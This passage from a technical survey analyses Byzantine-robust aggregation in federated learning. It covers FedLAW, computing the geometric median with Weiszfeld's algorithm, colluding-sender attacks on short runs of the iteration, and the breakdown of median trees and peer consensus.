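*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) also optimises weights, but uses the participants' losses instead of distances between models. Its method, FedLAW, minimises $\sum_i\alpha_iF_i(\theta)$ over the shared model $\theta$ and the weights $\alpha_i$, where $F_i$ is the loss on participant $i$'s data. No weight may exceed a cap, and at most a fixed number may be non-zero. In each round the server takes a trial step with the current weights, collects the participants' losses and gradients at the new point, adjusts the weights and then takes the actual step. This requires two exchanges with the participants per round instead of one.

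The paper says that earlier defences give equal weight to all the participants they keep, but this claim overlooks the auto-weighted median. The paper acknowledges that its objective for the weights and the set of permitted weights are both non-convex.

One of its two main theorems assumes an exact minimum that the other doesn't guarantee. The resilience theorem limits the error of the combined gradient for weights that exactly minimise this objective, provided that no hostile gradient is longer than the longest honest one. The convergence theorem shows only that the weights approach a critical point, and the paper doesn't show that every critical point is nearly optimal. The problem is worst in a setting the paper mentions, where the constraints allow only equal weights on some group of $n-f$ participants. The permitted weights are then a finite set of isolated points, each trivially a local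 minimum, so convergence to a critical point doesn't rule out any group, however many hostile participants it includes.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Parsa and colleagues simulated 200 participants, up to 40% of them malicious, and trained image classifiers under five kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10, when 40% of participants trained on false labels and data differed moderately between participants, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for the best alternative. When 40% sent reversed gradients and the data differed strongly, FedLAW reached 59.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best alternative, while training with the geometric median diverged. Under an attack that hides small shifts within the variation among honest submissions, FedLAW was about as good as the strongest alternatives. The weights usually settled within 20 rounds. Descent therefore found good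 weights in these tests. However, the attacks were general, and an attacker who knows the weighting scheme could look for submissions that create a bad local minimum.

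## Finding the median by gradient descent and Weiszfeld's algorithm

With fixed weights, the total distance is a convex function, so a server that keeps lowering it approaches the geometric median. But servers often stop after a few steps, and hostile senders can exploit this if the server starts from a badly chosen point.

### No general formula

The mean minimises the sum of squared distances. The slope of each squared distance is linear in $z$, so setting the sum of the slopes to zero gives a linear equation that can be solved directly. For the geometric median, the unit pulls must cancel, and each pull contains a square root that depends on $z$. Some cases have simple solutions, such as the four-model example, but eliminating the square roots generally leaves polynomial equations whose degree rises quickly with the number of points. Bajaj showed that even for five points, no formula built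 from arithmetic and roots gives the median in general, as Cohen and co-authors recount in *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time*.

Algorithms therefore approximate the median, often by finding a $(1+\gamma)$-approximate median, a point whose total distance to the input points is at most $1+\gamma$ times the lowest possible total.

### Following the subgradient

Let $f(z)=\sum_i\alpha_i\lVert z-w_i\rVert$, with weights that add up to 1. A subgradient of $f$ at $z$ is a vector $g$ such that $f(y)\ge f(z)+g\cdot(y-z)$ for every $y$. Away from the submitted models, the only subgradient is the gradient, a weighted sum of unit vectors:

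$$g(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\frac{z-w_i}{\lVert z-w_i\rVert}.$$

If $z$ coincides with $w_j$, any vector of length at most $\alpha_j$ can replace the undefined term. Subgradient descent repeats the update $z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\,g(z_t)$. Since $g$ has length at most 1, no step is longer than $\eta$, whatever hostile senders submit.

With a constant step size $\eta$, gradient descent can fail to converge when the median is at a kink in the objective. For a single model at 0 on a line, $f(z)=|z|$ has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, so a run started from $\eta/2$ alternates between $-\eta/2$ and $\eta/2$ forever. The same problem occurs in higher dimensions when the median is a submitted model $w_j$. Let $R_j$ be the combined pull of the other models at $w_j$, and suppose $s=\alpha_j-\lVert R_j\rVert$ is positive. The objective rises at a rate of at least $s$ in every direction from $w_j$,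 so by convexity the subgradient at any other point has length at least $s$. If an iterate comes within $\eta s/2$ of the median without hitting it, the next step is at least $\eta s$ long and lands more than $\eta s/2$ away.

To see how fast the method converges, expand the squared distance to the median $m$ after one step:

$$\lVert z_{t+1}-m\rVert^2\le\lVert z_t-m\rVert^2-2\eta\big(f(z_t)-f(m)\big)+\eta^2 .$$

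Summing over $T$ steps from a starting distance $D$ shows that the best point visited has a value within $D^2/(2\eta T)+\eta/2$ of the minimum. More steps shrink only the first term. Setting $\eta=D/\sqrt T$ makes the two terms equal and gives an error of at most $D/\sqrt T$, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many steps.

Each step needs the distances to all $n$ models, which takes time proportional to $nd$ for $d$ parameters. A version with faster steps picks model $i$ at random with probability $\alpha_i$ and moves towards it. On average this step has the same direction as the full one. *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time* first uses random samples to find a ball that contains the median, then takes these random steps inside the ball. The total time to reach accuracy $\gamma$ is of order $d/\gamma^2$, which doesn't depend on the number of models. This is useful for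 a rough answer, but an accuracy of 0.1% takes on the order of a million steps.

### Smoothing the kinks

Smoothing removes the oscillation. Pillutla and colleagues leave each distance $d$ unchanged if it exceeds a small threshold $\nu$, and otherwise replace it with

$$\frac{d^2}{2\nu}+\frac{\nu}{2}.$$

The two pieces meet at $d=\nu$ with the same value and slope. The smoothing raises the objective by at most $\nu/2$ and limits its curvature to $1/\nu$. *Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning* (2020) derives the same function, up to a constant, from the Moreau envelope, a standard smoothing technique. The envelope of the distance to $w_i$ at $z$ is the minimum of $\lVert y-w_i\rVert+\lVert z-y\rVert^2/(2\nu)$ over all points $y$. Applying the envelope to the $L^1$ distance smooths the coordinate-wise median.

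Gradient descent with step $\nu$ comes within $D^2/(2\nu T)$ of the smoothed minimum after $T$ steps. Adding the smoothing error $\nu/2$ and choosing the best $\nu$ gives $D/\sqrt T$ again, so smoothing alone doesn't improve the worst case. It does help when combined with Nesterov's acceleration, which uses momentum from earlier steps and lowers the $D^2/(2\nu T)$ term to $2D^2/(\nu T^2)$. With the best $\nu$, the total error is then at most $2D/T$. By these bounds, 2,000 accelerated steps or a million plain ones are enough for an error of $D/1000$.

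### Weiszfeld's algorithm

Weiszfeld's algorithm needs no step size. It follows from the fact that $(d-a)^2\ge0$, which rearranges to

$$d\le\frac{d^2}{2a}+\frac a2\qquad\text{for any }a>0,$$

with equality when $d=a$. Let $d_i=\lVert z_t-w_i\rVert$ be the distances at the current point. Applying the inequality to every distance, with $a=d_i$, gives a quadratic upper bound on the objective that touches it at $z_t$:

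$$Q(z)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\left(\frac{\lVert z-w_i\rVert^2}{d_i}+d_i\right).$$

Minimising $Q$ is a least-squares problem, and its solution is a weighted mean:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{\sum_i(\alpha_i/d_i)\,w_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i/d_i}.$$

The objective cannot rise, because $f(z_{t+1})\le Q(z_{t+1})\le Q(z_t)=f(z_t)$. *FedReFT* (2025) derives the algorithm this way, while *A De-singularity Subgradient Approach for the Extended Weber Location Problem* (2024) describes it as iteratively reweighted least squares.

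The same step is also gradient descent. Write $L_t=\sum_i\alpha_i/d_i$. The gradient at $z_t$ is

$$\nabla f(z_t)=\sum_i\frac{\alpha_i}{d_i}(z_t-w_i)=L_t\,(z_t-z_{t+1}),$$

and therefore $z_{t+1}=z_t-\nabla f(z_t)/L_t$. The step size $1/L_t$ adapts to the position, being long when all models are far away and short when one of them is close. Pillutla and colleagues use this form to prove that each step lowers the smoothed objective by at least $\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2/(2L_t)$, where $\nabla f$ is now the smoothed gradient and $L_t$ uses the thresholded distances.

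In the four-model example with the hostile model at (10,10), the median is (0.5,0.5). If the estimate starts at the mean, its two coordinates stay equal at every step.

| Steps taken | Each coordinate | Total distance | Share of the hostile model in the weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.750 | 20.661 | 25% |
| 1 | 1.324 | 16.869 | 10.1% |
| 2 | 0.744 | 15.715 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 0.570 | 15.570 | 2.1% |
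| 4 | 0.522 | 15.558 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.508 | 15.557 | 1.8% |

From here on, each step reduces the remaining error to about a third. In general, if the median is not a submitted model, each step near it multiplies the error by at most $1-\lambda_{\min}/L$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest curvature of $f$ at the median and $L$ is the value of $L_t$ there. This factor is smaller in high dimension because the curvature is nearly the same in every direction. For ten models that differ by independent noise, the factor is about 1/9, and for a hundred, about 1/99. This helps explain why Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five steps gave a high-quality solution, and why they saw no need for acceleration.

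### Landing on a submitted model

If an iterate equals a submitted model $w_j$, the formula divides by zero. Close to $w_j$, the weight $\alpha_j/d_j$ dominates the mean, so the next iterate is also close to $w_j$. *The Fermat-Torricelli Problem and Weiszfeld's Algorithm in the Light of Convex Analysis* (2013) therefore defines the next iterate at $w_j$ to be $w_j$ itself, which keeps the map continuous. The algorithm then stops there, whether or not $w_j$ is the median. *FedReFT* incorrectly states that the algorithm avoids such points by construction.

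Harold Kuhn proved in the early 1970s that the iterates converge to the median if none of them lands on a submitted model. According to *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, he also showed that only countably many starting points fail, so an iterate is very unlikely to land on a submitted model by accident.

However, hostile senders can deliberately make the algorithm land on a submitted model. Suppose the server starts from the mean of ten models, and two of the ten participants collude to make the result $U$. One submits $U$, and the other submits $9U$ minus the sum of the eight honest models. The mean is then $U$, so the unmodified algorithm starts at a submitted model and never leaves it.

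Vardi and Zhang repaired the algorithm in 2000. Their step also follows from the quadratic bound if one applies it only to the other models and keeps the distance to $w_j$ exact. Let $\tilde z$ be the Weiszfeld step computed without $w_j$. Minimising the mixed bound gives

$$z_{t+1}=w_j+\max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\alpha_j}{\lVert R_j\rVert}\Big)(\tilde z-w_j).$$

If $\lVert R_j\rVert\le\alpha_j$, the pull of the other models is too weak to move the point, so $w_j$ is the median and the algorithm stays there. Otherwise, the algorithm moves away from $w_j$ and lowers the objective. In the attack just described, if the honest models are close together and far from $U$, the first repaired step covers about 74% of the distance from $U$ to them.

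Another repair is to choose a better starting point. The server finds the submitted model with the smallest total distance to all the others and takes one repaired step from it. Unless that model is already the median, the new point has a lower objective value than any submitted model. The objective never rises afterwards, so no later iterate can land on a submitted model. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated PCA and Low Rank Column-wise Sensing* (2023) quotes a convergence theorem that uses a special starting point in this way. The drawback is that the server has to compute all pairwise distances.

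Many implementations replace $d_i$ in the weights with $\max(\nu,d_i)$ to avoid dividing by zero. Pillutla and colleagues show that this fix is exactly Weiszfeld's algorithm for their smoothed objective, and they use $\nu=10^{-6}$ in their experiments.

Neither the Vardi–Zhang step nor the threshold makes a short run safe. When the distance $d$ from $w_j$ is small but above the threshold, one step changes it to about $d\,\lVert R_j\rVert/\alpha_j$. In the two-colluder attack, $\lVert R_j\rVert/\alpha_j$ is about 7, so with a threshold of $10^{-6}$ the distance from $U$ is about 0.000007 after one step and only 0.00034 after three. The Vardi–Zhang step escapes from an exact hit, but the colluders can aim to miss by a millionth instead, which makes the escape as slow as with the threshold.

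The same ratio determines how fast the algorithm converges when the median is a submitted model. If $\lVert R_j\rVert<\alpha_j$, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. If $\lVert R_j\rVert=\alpha_j$, the factor approaches 1. For example, take equal weights and models at $(0,0)$, $(0.5,0.866)$ and $(0.5,-0.866)$. The angle at the origin is 120 degrees, and the median is the origin. One step from a point $(x,0)$ with small positive $x$ reduces the error to about $x(1-1.5x)$, so after $t$ steps the error is about $2/(3t)$.

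*Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation* (2017) reports that Vardi and Zhang proved their algorithm converges but measured its speed only empirically. *RoPoLL* (2026), which uses the geometric median to combine scores from a panel of language models, says they proved that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step whenever the points don't lie on one line, but the 120-degree triangle is a counterexample. Other researchers have since proved slower general rates, as *On the Robust PCA and Weiszfeld's Algorithm* (2019) recounts.

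For the thresholded version, Pillutla and colleagues prove

$$f(z_t)-f(m)\le\frac{2D^2}{\bar\nu\,t}+\frac\nu2,$$

where $D$ is the distance from the starting point to the median and $\bar\nu$ is the smallest thresholded distance between any iterate so far and any submitted model. If the iterates stay well away from the submitted models, the number of steps needed for an error $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon$. In the worst case it grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. If an iterate comes within a millionth of a submitted model, the bound after three steps is about $670{,}000\,D^2$, which is useless.

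### Computing each step with secure averaging

Robust Federated Aggregation (RFA), the method of Pillutla and colleagues, can use secure averaging because every Weiszfeld step is a weighted mean.

1. The server sends the current point $z_t$ to the participants.
2. Each participant computes its own distance and weight, $\beta_i=\alpha_i/\max(\nu,\lVert z_t-w_i\rVert)$.
3. The protocol returns $\sum_i\beta_iw_i/\sum_i\beta_i$ to the server, without revealing any $w_i$ or $\beta_i$ to the server or to other participants.
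4. The server uses this average as $z_{t+1}$ and repeats the process with the same local models.

One secure average among $m$ participants requires communication of order $md+m^2$. The first term dominates for large models. For example, with a hundred participants and a million parameters, $md=10^8$ but $m^2=10^4$. RFA makes three calls to secure averaging per training round, so it needs three times as much communication as a single average. Participants also have to stay online for all three calls, and the server learns three weighted averages instead of one. Even participants with corrupt models have to compute their weights $\beta_i$ correctly.

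Three steps have become a common setting. *FedSECA* (2024), for example, uses three in its comparison with RFA. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (2021) describes the repeated exchanges as a heavy burden and reduces it by having participants transmit their weighted models by radio at the same time on the same channel. The signals add up, so the receiver gets the sum directly. The method starts each search for the median from the current shared model.

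### Faster algorithms and larger models

Weiszfeld's algorithm is simple, but its worst-case guarantees are weak. *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time* compares the running times of several alternatives for computing a $(1+\gamma)$-approximate median. The times below omit any logarithmic factors in $n$ and $d$, except in the last row.

| Method | Running time |
|---|---|
| Random subgradient steps (2016) | $d/\gamma^2$ |
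| Multiplicative weights (2013) | $d\,n^{4/3}/\gamma^{8/3}$ |
| Standard interior-point method (1997) | $(d^3+d^2n)\sqrt n\,\log(1/\gamma)$ |
| Nearly-linear-time method (2016) | $nd\,\log^3(n/\gamma)$ |

The standard interior-point method is hopeless for a million parameters, since $d^3$ is then $10^{18}$. The nearly-linear-time method takes only a logarithmic factor longer than reading the submitted models. It replaces the objective with

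$$f_t(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[q_i-\ln(1+q_i)\Big],\qquad q_i=\sqrt{1+t^2\lVert x-w_i\rVert^2},$$

which smooths each distance on a scale of about $1/t$. For small $t$ the minimum is easy to find. As $t$ grows, the minimiser $x_t$ traces a curve, called the central path, that leads to the geometric median.

Standard theory allows only small increases in $t$, so each constant-factor gain in accuracy takes about $\sqrt n$ of them. Cohen and co-authors prove that even when $t$ grows by a constant factor, $x_t$ can move far only along the direction in which $f_t$ has the smallest curvature. The algorithm finds this direction, searches along it for a point close to the next minimiser, and finishes with ordinary descent. This reduces the number of increases needed to about $\log(n/\gamma)$. Each descent step takes little computation because the matrix of second derivatives is close to a multiple of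 the identity minus a single outer product, and a matrix of that form has an explicit inverse.

Chen and colleagues base their server's running time on this algorithm. Pillutla and colleagues call it a landmark theoretical construction but consider its practical use unclear.

A server that sees the individual models can make Weiszfeld's algorithm cheaper when there are few participants and many parameters. Every iterate is a weighted mean $z=\sum_ic_iw_i$ with weights that add up to 1, so its distances follow from the pairwise distances $D_{ij}$ between submitted models:

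$$\lVert z-w_j\rVert^2=\sum_ic_iD_{ij}^2-\frac12\sum_{i,k}c_ic_kD_{ik}^2 .$$

After computing the $D_{ij}$ once, the server updates only the $n$ coefficients $c_i$, so the time per step no longer depends on the number of parameters. This saves time overall if the algorithm runs for more than about $n/4$ steps, or about three steps for ten participants and 25 for a hundred.

In 2021, Acharya and colleagues proposed a block-coordinate version for the gradients of large models. In each training step, the server computes the geometric median only over a small block of coordinates in which the gradients are large. A memory carries the skipped coordinates' contributions over to later steps. The result is the ordinary median if the block contains one coordinate, and the full geometric median if it contains all of them. If the server ranks coordinates by their total size over all submissions, a hostile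 sender can influence the choice of block by sending huge entries.

### What an unfinished search guarantees

The triangle proof of the deviation bound uses only the fact that the median's objective value is no higher than that of the comparison point $p$. It therefore also covers points that are nearly as good. Suppose that $f(z)\le f(p)+\varepsilon$, that attackers hold a share $a<1/2$ of the weight, and that all honest models lie within $r$ of $p$. The same steps then give

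$$\lVert z-p\rVert\le\frac{2(1-a)}{1-2a}\,r+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2a}.$$

For a $(1+\gamma)$-approximate median, $\varepsilon$ is $\gamma f(m)$, which gives the lemma that Chen and colleagues prove. But $f(m)$ includes the distances to hostile models, so attackers can loosen the tolerance by sending distant vectors. In the four-model example, a tolerance of 0.1% allows the point $(1.37, 1.37)$ if the hostile model is at $(1000, 1000)$, and $(501, 501)$ if it is at $(10^6, 10^6)$.

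Chen and colleagues avoid this by discarding very long vectors before computing the median. They set the cut-off in proportion to the dimension $d$, so that averages from groups without hostile machines are very probably kept. They also choose $\gamma=1/N$, where $N$ is the total number of training examples. The additional error is then of order $d/N$, which is small compared with the existing statistical error.

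A fixed number of steps doesn't guarantee any particular tolerance. When the server starts from the mean and the hostile model is at $(T,T)$ with $T$ large, $k$ Weiszfeld steps bring each coordinate to about

$$\frac{T}{3^{k+1}+1}.$$

For $T=1000$ the sequence is 250, 100, 36, 12.5. After three steps the result is still far from the median, and its distance from the median grows in proportion to $T$. Eight steps are enough for $T=1000$, but for $T=10^6$ they leave each coordinate at about 51. With any fixed number of steps from the mean, one sender can move the result arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point is $1/n$, the same as for the mean. The convergence bound of Pillutla and colleagues holds when starting from the mean, but it depends on the starting distance $D$, which the attacker controls.

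Starting from the current shared model is safer. Weiszfeld steps never raise the objective, so the bound applies with $p$ equal to the starting point and $\varepsilon=0$. After any number of steps, the result's distance from the shared model is at most $2(1-a)/(1-2a)$ times the length of the longest honest update. The thresholded version adds at most $\nu/(2(1-2a))$ to this bound. A single participant can still stall training for a round, though not take control, by returning the shared model almost unchanged. With ten participants and a threshold of $10^{-6}$, the distance from the shared model grows at most about ninefold per step and is still below 0.001 after three steps, even if the nine honest updates have length 1 and all point the same way.

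The server can avoid both problems by continuing until it can prove that the objective is low enough. By convexity, the remaining gap is at most $\lVert g(z)\rVert\,\lVert z-m\rVert$. The next Weiszfeld step reveals the gradient, and the triangle argument limits the distance to the median. For any group $S$ with more than half the total weight, let $b$ be the weight outside $S$. Then

$$f(z)-f(m)\le\lVert g(z)\rVert\cdot\frac{2}{1-2b}\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\lVert w_i-z\rVert .$$

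The server can choose the nearest three quarters of the models as $S$, which keeps a few distant vectors from inflating the bound. After three steps in the original example, with the hostile model at (10,10), the bound is 0.155, while the actual gap in the weighted objective is 0.0035. The bound tightens as the gradient shrinks. If the median is a submitted model, the gradient doesn't shrink to zero, so the server has to use a smoothed version of the test. Under secure averaging, the server can't apply the test directly because it doesn't see the individual distances.

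*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) also distinguishes taking a fixed number of Weiszfeld steps from certifying the objective value. In its convergence bound for non-convex losses, the errors from approximate aggregation are averaged over the training rounds, so they don't compound. The paper tests the certificate on an artificial quadratic problem with 20 honest workers and five additional senders, which were either harmless or hostile. In each round, the server took eight Weiszfeld steps, then checked a bound on the objective gap and continued only if the bound was too large. All 3,000 rounds passed the check after eight steps, and the largest certified aggregation error was $1.9\times10^{-5}$, against a limit of $10^{-3}$. Eight steps were therefore more than enough for this problem and attack, in which the hostile vectors were of limited size.

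## Repeated medianization in trees and among peers

The methods described so far use a single server to combine all the models. Some systems have too many participants for one server, or have no server that everybody trusts, so they combine models in several places and then combine the results. Repeated medianization does this by taking medians of earlier medians. In a tree, participants form small groups, each group passes its median up to the next level, and the median at the top becomes the shared model. In a peer network, every participant replaces its own model with a median of the models it has received, and repeats this for many rounds.

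Repeated medianization takes new medians of earlier ones, whereas Weiszfeld's algorithm repeatedly takes weighted means of the same submissions to find one median. Repeated medianization also differs from Andrew Siegel's repeated-median regression, from 1982, which fits a line to data by taking the median slope from each data point to all the others, and then the median of those medians. Each inner median in Siegel's method uses the whole data set, so a clear majority of good points prevails in almost all the medians that matter. A group in a tree has only a few inputs, and hostile ones may outnumber the honest ones in that group even if they are rare overall.

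### The remedian

Rousseeuw and Bassett proposed the tree of medians for single numbers in 1990 to save memory, and called it the remedian. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (Labo, 2024) describes the method as using $k$ rows of $b$ cells, where $b$ is odd. Incoming values fill the first row. When a row is full, the computer writes its median into the next row and empties the full one. After $b^k$ values, the median of the last row is the final result. With $b=11$ and $k=6$, the computer stores at most 66 values at a time to summarise about 1.77 million.

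To control the median of one group, an attacker needs $\lceil b/2\rceil$ of its $b$ inputs. To control the median of a group of medians, the attacker must control $\lceil b/2\rceil$ of those, each of which again takes $\lceil b/2\rceil$ inputs. By induction, the breakdown point is

$$\left(\frac{\lceil b/2\rceil}{b}\right)^{k}.$$

With groups of three, an attacker who can choose positions in the tree needs to control far fewer inputs than it would against a single median of all the inputs.

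| Inputs | Levels | Needed against the tree | Needed against a flat median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 4 (44%) | 5 |
| 27 | 3 | 8 (30%) | 14 |
| 81 | 4 | 16 (20%) | 41 |

Suppose that five honest participants submit 0 and four hostile ones submit 9. If the groups are (0, 0, 0), (0, 9, 9) and (0, 9, 9), their medians are 0, 9 and 9, so the tree returns the median of those, 9. The median of all nine inputs taken together is 0.

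The same arithmetic can help honest participants. If the groups are (9, 9, 9), (0, 0, 9) and (0, 0, 9), the tree returns 0 although five of the nine inputs are hostile. In general, a tree of threes with $k$ levels may withstand up to $3^k-2^k$ hostile inputs if they are concentrated in a few branches, which might happen if an attacker compromised all the machines in one region. The server can't rely on this, because the attacker may know the tree.

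Wide, shallow trees are safer than deep ones. As $b$ grows, the breakdown point approaches $2^{-k}$, whereas adding levels lowers it towards zero. The six-level tree with $b=11$ breaks down when the attacker controls 2.6% of the inputs. A two-level tree with groups of 1,331 covers the same number of inputs and breaks down only at 25%, but it requires storing up to 2,662 values. Labo recommends wide remedians to organisations that have enough storage.

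### Random placement

An attacker who can't choose positions is much weaker. Suppose that each input is hostile with probability $p$, independently of the others. A group of three is corrupted if at least two of its members are, which happens with probability

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3 .$$

The groups at the next level consist of separate branches, so the same formula applies with the new probability. Starting from 0.30, the probability falls to 0.216 after one level, 0.120 after two and 0.040 after three. The three-level tree has 27 inputs, of which the attacker controls about eight on average. Eight well-placed inputs would be enough to take over the tree, but when the attacker's inputs are placed at random, the attack succeeds 4% of the time. A flat median of the same 27 inputs would fail 1.4% of the time.

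Under the formula, each level lowers the probability of corruption if it is below one half, raises it if it is above, and leaves it unchanged at exactly one half. The change is slow near one half, and three levels lower a probability of 0.45 only to 0.336.

Random placement works only if the attacker can't react to it. If the server publishes the tree and the attacker then chooses which participants to compromise, the breakdown count in the table applies. Rearranging the tree every round keeps a fixed group of hostile participants from holding a good position, but with a failure rate of 4% per round, the attacker still succeeds several times over hundreds of rounds. The server would need more levels, wider groups or a limit on how far one round can move the model.

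Rousseeuw and Bassett used the same recursion to find the remedian's distribution when all inputs are honest. If an input falls below $x$ with probability $F$, the median of three falls below $x$ with probability $3F^2-2F^3$. As the number of levels grows, this probability approaches 0 for every $x$ below the population median and 1 for every $x$ above it, so the remedian converges to the population median.

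This convergence is slower than for a flat median. Near one half, the formula multiplies a small deviation by 1.5, so each extra level triples the number of inputs but makes the typical error only about 1.5 times smaller. Tripling the inputs to a flat median makes its error about 1.73 times smaller. When groups are wide, their medians are nearly normally distributed. The variance of the median of $b$ normal values is about $\pi/2$ times that of their mean, so each level after the first raises the variance by a factor of about 1.57 compared with a flat median of all the inputs.

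Trees of geometric medians nearly avoid this loss in high dimension. Models that differ by independent noise are almost equally far from one another, so the geometric median of three such models is almost exactly their mean. If every participant is honest, the tree therefore returns nearly the mean of all the models.

### Deviation constants multiply

With vectors, hostile inputs can also shift the result of a tree that they don't control. To bound the shift, suppose that all honest models lie within $r$ of a point $p$, and that the deviation constant for one group is $C$. Every group with few enough hostile members then has a median within $Cr$ of $p$. These medians serve as the honest models at the next level, with $Cr$ in place of $r$, so the next median lies within $C^2r$ of $p$. After $k$ levels, the bound is $C^kr$.

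When one input in three is bad, the Euclidean bound gives $C=2/\sqrt3\approx1.155$ per level. This compounds to 1.333 after two levels, 1.540 after three and 1.778 after four. The triangle bound gives 4 per level, which compounds to 256 after four levels.

The constants really do multiply, at least in the plane. Put $p$ at the origin and take $r=1$.

- In one group, the honest models are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866), and a hostile participant submits (1, 0.577). Seen from the hostile model, the two honest ones are 120 degrees apart, so it is the group's geometric median.
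- A mirror-image group has the median (1, −0.577).
- In the last group, two hostile participants both submit (1.333, 0), and that is the group's median.

Seen from (1.333, 0), the other two medians are again 120 degrees apart, so the tree returns (1.333, 0). Rotating copies of this arrangement and adding a hostile branch at each level achieves the bound for every depth.

The example uses four hostile inputs out of nine, which could have taken over the tree if placed differently. With only three, the worst result for any placement is at distance 1.254 in a two-level tree, compared with at most 1.155 for a flat geometric median, so the tree is less accurate as well as easier to break.

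Trees of coordinate-wise medians don't accumulate error in this way. By box validity, the median of a group with an honest majority lies in the honest box. The same holds at every level, so the result stays in that box however deep the tree is. But the box is large in high dimension, so a tree of geometric medians may still have a much better bound.

Chen and colleagues' method averages gradients within groups and then takes the geometric median of those averages. It has the same structure as a two-level tree, but a single hostile member can corrupt its group's average.

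### How one peer can stall everybody else

A peer network has no top level to produce a single result. The participants have to bring their models together through repeated exchanges, and each participant may receive a different set of vectors.

Suppose one of five peers is Byzantine and the four honest ones hold the values 0, 0, 1 and 1. In each round, each honest peer sends its value to all the others and moves to the median of its own value and the four it receives. The Byzantine peer sends 0 to the peers at 0 and 1 to the peers at 1. A peer at 0 then has the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, whose median is 0, and a peer at 1 has 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, whose median is 1. No honest peer moves, and the Byzantine peer can keep them apart forever by repeating this every round.

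Replacing the median with a trimmed mean solves the problem. If each peer drops the smallest and largest values and averages the other three, the peers at 0 move to 1/3 and the peers at 1 move to 2/3. The gap shrinks from 1 to 1/3 in one round and to 1/9 in two.

The difference comes from how much a single value can matter. The two sides' lists differ only in the Byzantine entry, but this entry breaks the tie between two equal groups, so it moves the median across the whole gap. In the trimmed mean it moves the result by at most a third of the gap. More generally, suppose that $n$ peers include $f$ Byzantine ones, and that all honest values reach everybody and lie within an interval of length $G$. After dropping the $f$ smallest and $f$ largest values, one peer's result can exceed another's by at most

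$$\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G .$$

In the extreme case, all $f$ Byzantine values are below the honest ones in one peer's list and above them in the other's. The two peers then keep the same honest values, except that one keeps the $f$ smallest and the other keeps the $f$ largest. The factor is below 1 exactly when $n>3f$, so trimmed means always bring the honest peers together if fewer than a third of the peers are Byzantine.

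The peers can stall even without exact ties at the start. If the honest values are 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1, the Byzantine peer can place each recipient's median anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. It can set two medians to 0.1 and two to 0.9, then hold them there. With $f$ Byzantine peers, an attacker can hold any two groups in place, even if they are unequal, as long as their sizes differ by less than $f$, because it can give each group's value a majority in its own members' lists.

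Repeated geometric medians can fail in the same way in any dimension, so that the peers never agree. If three of the five vectors a peer holds are $u$ and the other two are $v$, their geometric median is $u$, however far apart $u$ and $v$ are. No single-round guarantee rules this out, because each peer's median is an honest vector, well within the deviation bound.

One might try to prevent the attack by stopping the Byzantine peer from sending different vectors to different peers. Reliable broadcast is a protocol that ensures that no two honest peers accept different vectors from the same sender. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) assumes a version in which a Byzantine peer may still reach some peers and not others, which is enough to keep honest peers from reaching agreement by taking medians. Suppose there are eight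 peers, two of them Byzantine, with three honest peers at 0 and three at 1. One Byzantine peer sends 0 only to the peers at 0, and the other sends 1 only to the peers at 1. Each honest peer then holds seven values, four of which equal its own, so the median leaves its value unchanged.

Cambus and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a variant of minimum-diameter averaging in which each peer takes the geometric median of the chosen group instead of the mean. In the two-camp example, every group of six has the same diameter, so a peer can choose one in which its own camp has the majority. The algorithm therefore doesn't always converge.

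If all honest peers had identical lists, they would compute the same median and agree at once. Guaranteeing identical lists takes at least $f+1$ rounds of communication. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) requires such exact agreement when it extends its bounds from a trusted server to peers. The alternative, approximate agreement, requires only that the honest peers end up within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of one another, and that they keep their vector if they all start with the same one.

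### Keeping replicated servers together

Medians do bring parameters together under some conditions. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) uses them to remove the assumption that the server is honest. Its method, ByzSGD, runs several copies of the server, up to $f$ of which may be Byzantine, on a network that may delay messages for any length of time.

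All servers start from the same parameters. In each training step, every worker takes the coordinate-wise median of the parameter vectors it receives from the servers, computes a gradient at that point and sends it to every server. Each server combines the gradients by minimum-diameter averaging and updates its own parameters. The gradients that arrive in time may differ between servers, so their parameters drift apart. Every $T$ steps, each server therefore replaces its parameters with the coordinate-wise median of the first $q$ parameter vectors that reach it.

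A server can wait for at most $n-f$ vectors, since the $f$ Byzantine servers may stay silent, but it needs at least $2f+2$, one more than an honest majority requires. ByzSGD therefore needs $n\ge3f+2$ servers. The total number of workers must also be more than three times the number of Byzantine workers.

The proof tracks $\Delta$, the range of the honest servers' values summed over all coordinates. Honest values form a majority of every list, so each median stays within the honest range and $\Delta$ can't increase. The largest Euclidean distance between honest servers may increase, so the proof doesn't use it. To show that $\Delta$ decreases on average, El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that every possible pattern of message deliveries occurs with probability at least $\rho>0$. For each coordinate, they split the servers into a group with high values and a group with low values. One of these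 groups contains most of the honest servers, and in some delivery pattern every server hears mainly from that group. The range then falls to at most three quarters of its old value. In all other patterns it doesn't grow, so its expected value shrinks by some factor $m<1$.

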